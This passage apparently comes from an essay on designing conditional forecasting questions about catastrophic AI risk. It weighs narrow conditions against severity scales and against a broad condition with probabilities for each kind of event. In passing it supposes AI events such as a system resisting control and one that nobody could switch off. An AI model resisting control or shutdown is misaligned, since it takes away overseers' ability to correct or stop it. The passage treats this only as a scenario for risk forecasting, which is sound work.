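The question writer could ask about several narrow conditions instead of one broad one. The forecaster in the last example would get 8.1% of the maximum, more than from any single condition in the table, if she learned whether the event was an accident, misuse or a system resisting control, or that none of these had happened. Separate conditions also show where experts disagree, so no one has to infer it from their weights.

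But each condition needs its own criteria and its own pair of forecasts, and some of the probabilities will be too small to estimate easily. More than one kind of event may also happen before the deadline, but asking which comes first puts each future under only one condition.

Forecasters can use a graded scale of severity instead of a single threshold. They give a probability for each of several ranges of harm, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion, and a probability of catastrophe after an event in each range. The ranges should use numbers, because people find it hard to agree on shades of meaning. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians judging whether a drug's harm was preventable reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.54. Kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had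 to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable.

A severity scale doesn't distinguish between kinds of incident. A forecaster may learn less about the risk of losing control of AI from a $100 billion computer outage than from a $1 billion attack by a system that nobody could switch off.

The easiest approach is to keep one broad condition and ask forecasters how likely each kind of event would be if the condition were met. This adds only a few numbers to the survey, and it covers events the question writer didn't think of if the list includes "other". However, these probabilities are hard to check. If the condition is met, forecasters will see only one kind of event, which is little evidence about whether 70% or 10% was the better probability for it.

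The broad condition with its mix is best for a short survey, because busy experts may not finish anything longer. If the experts can give several hours, the writer should use separate conditions for misuse and autonomous failure, and add the severity scale only where the size of the harm would change their answers.
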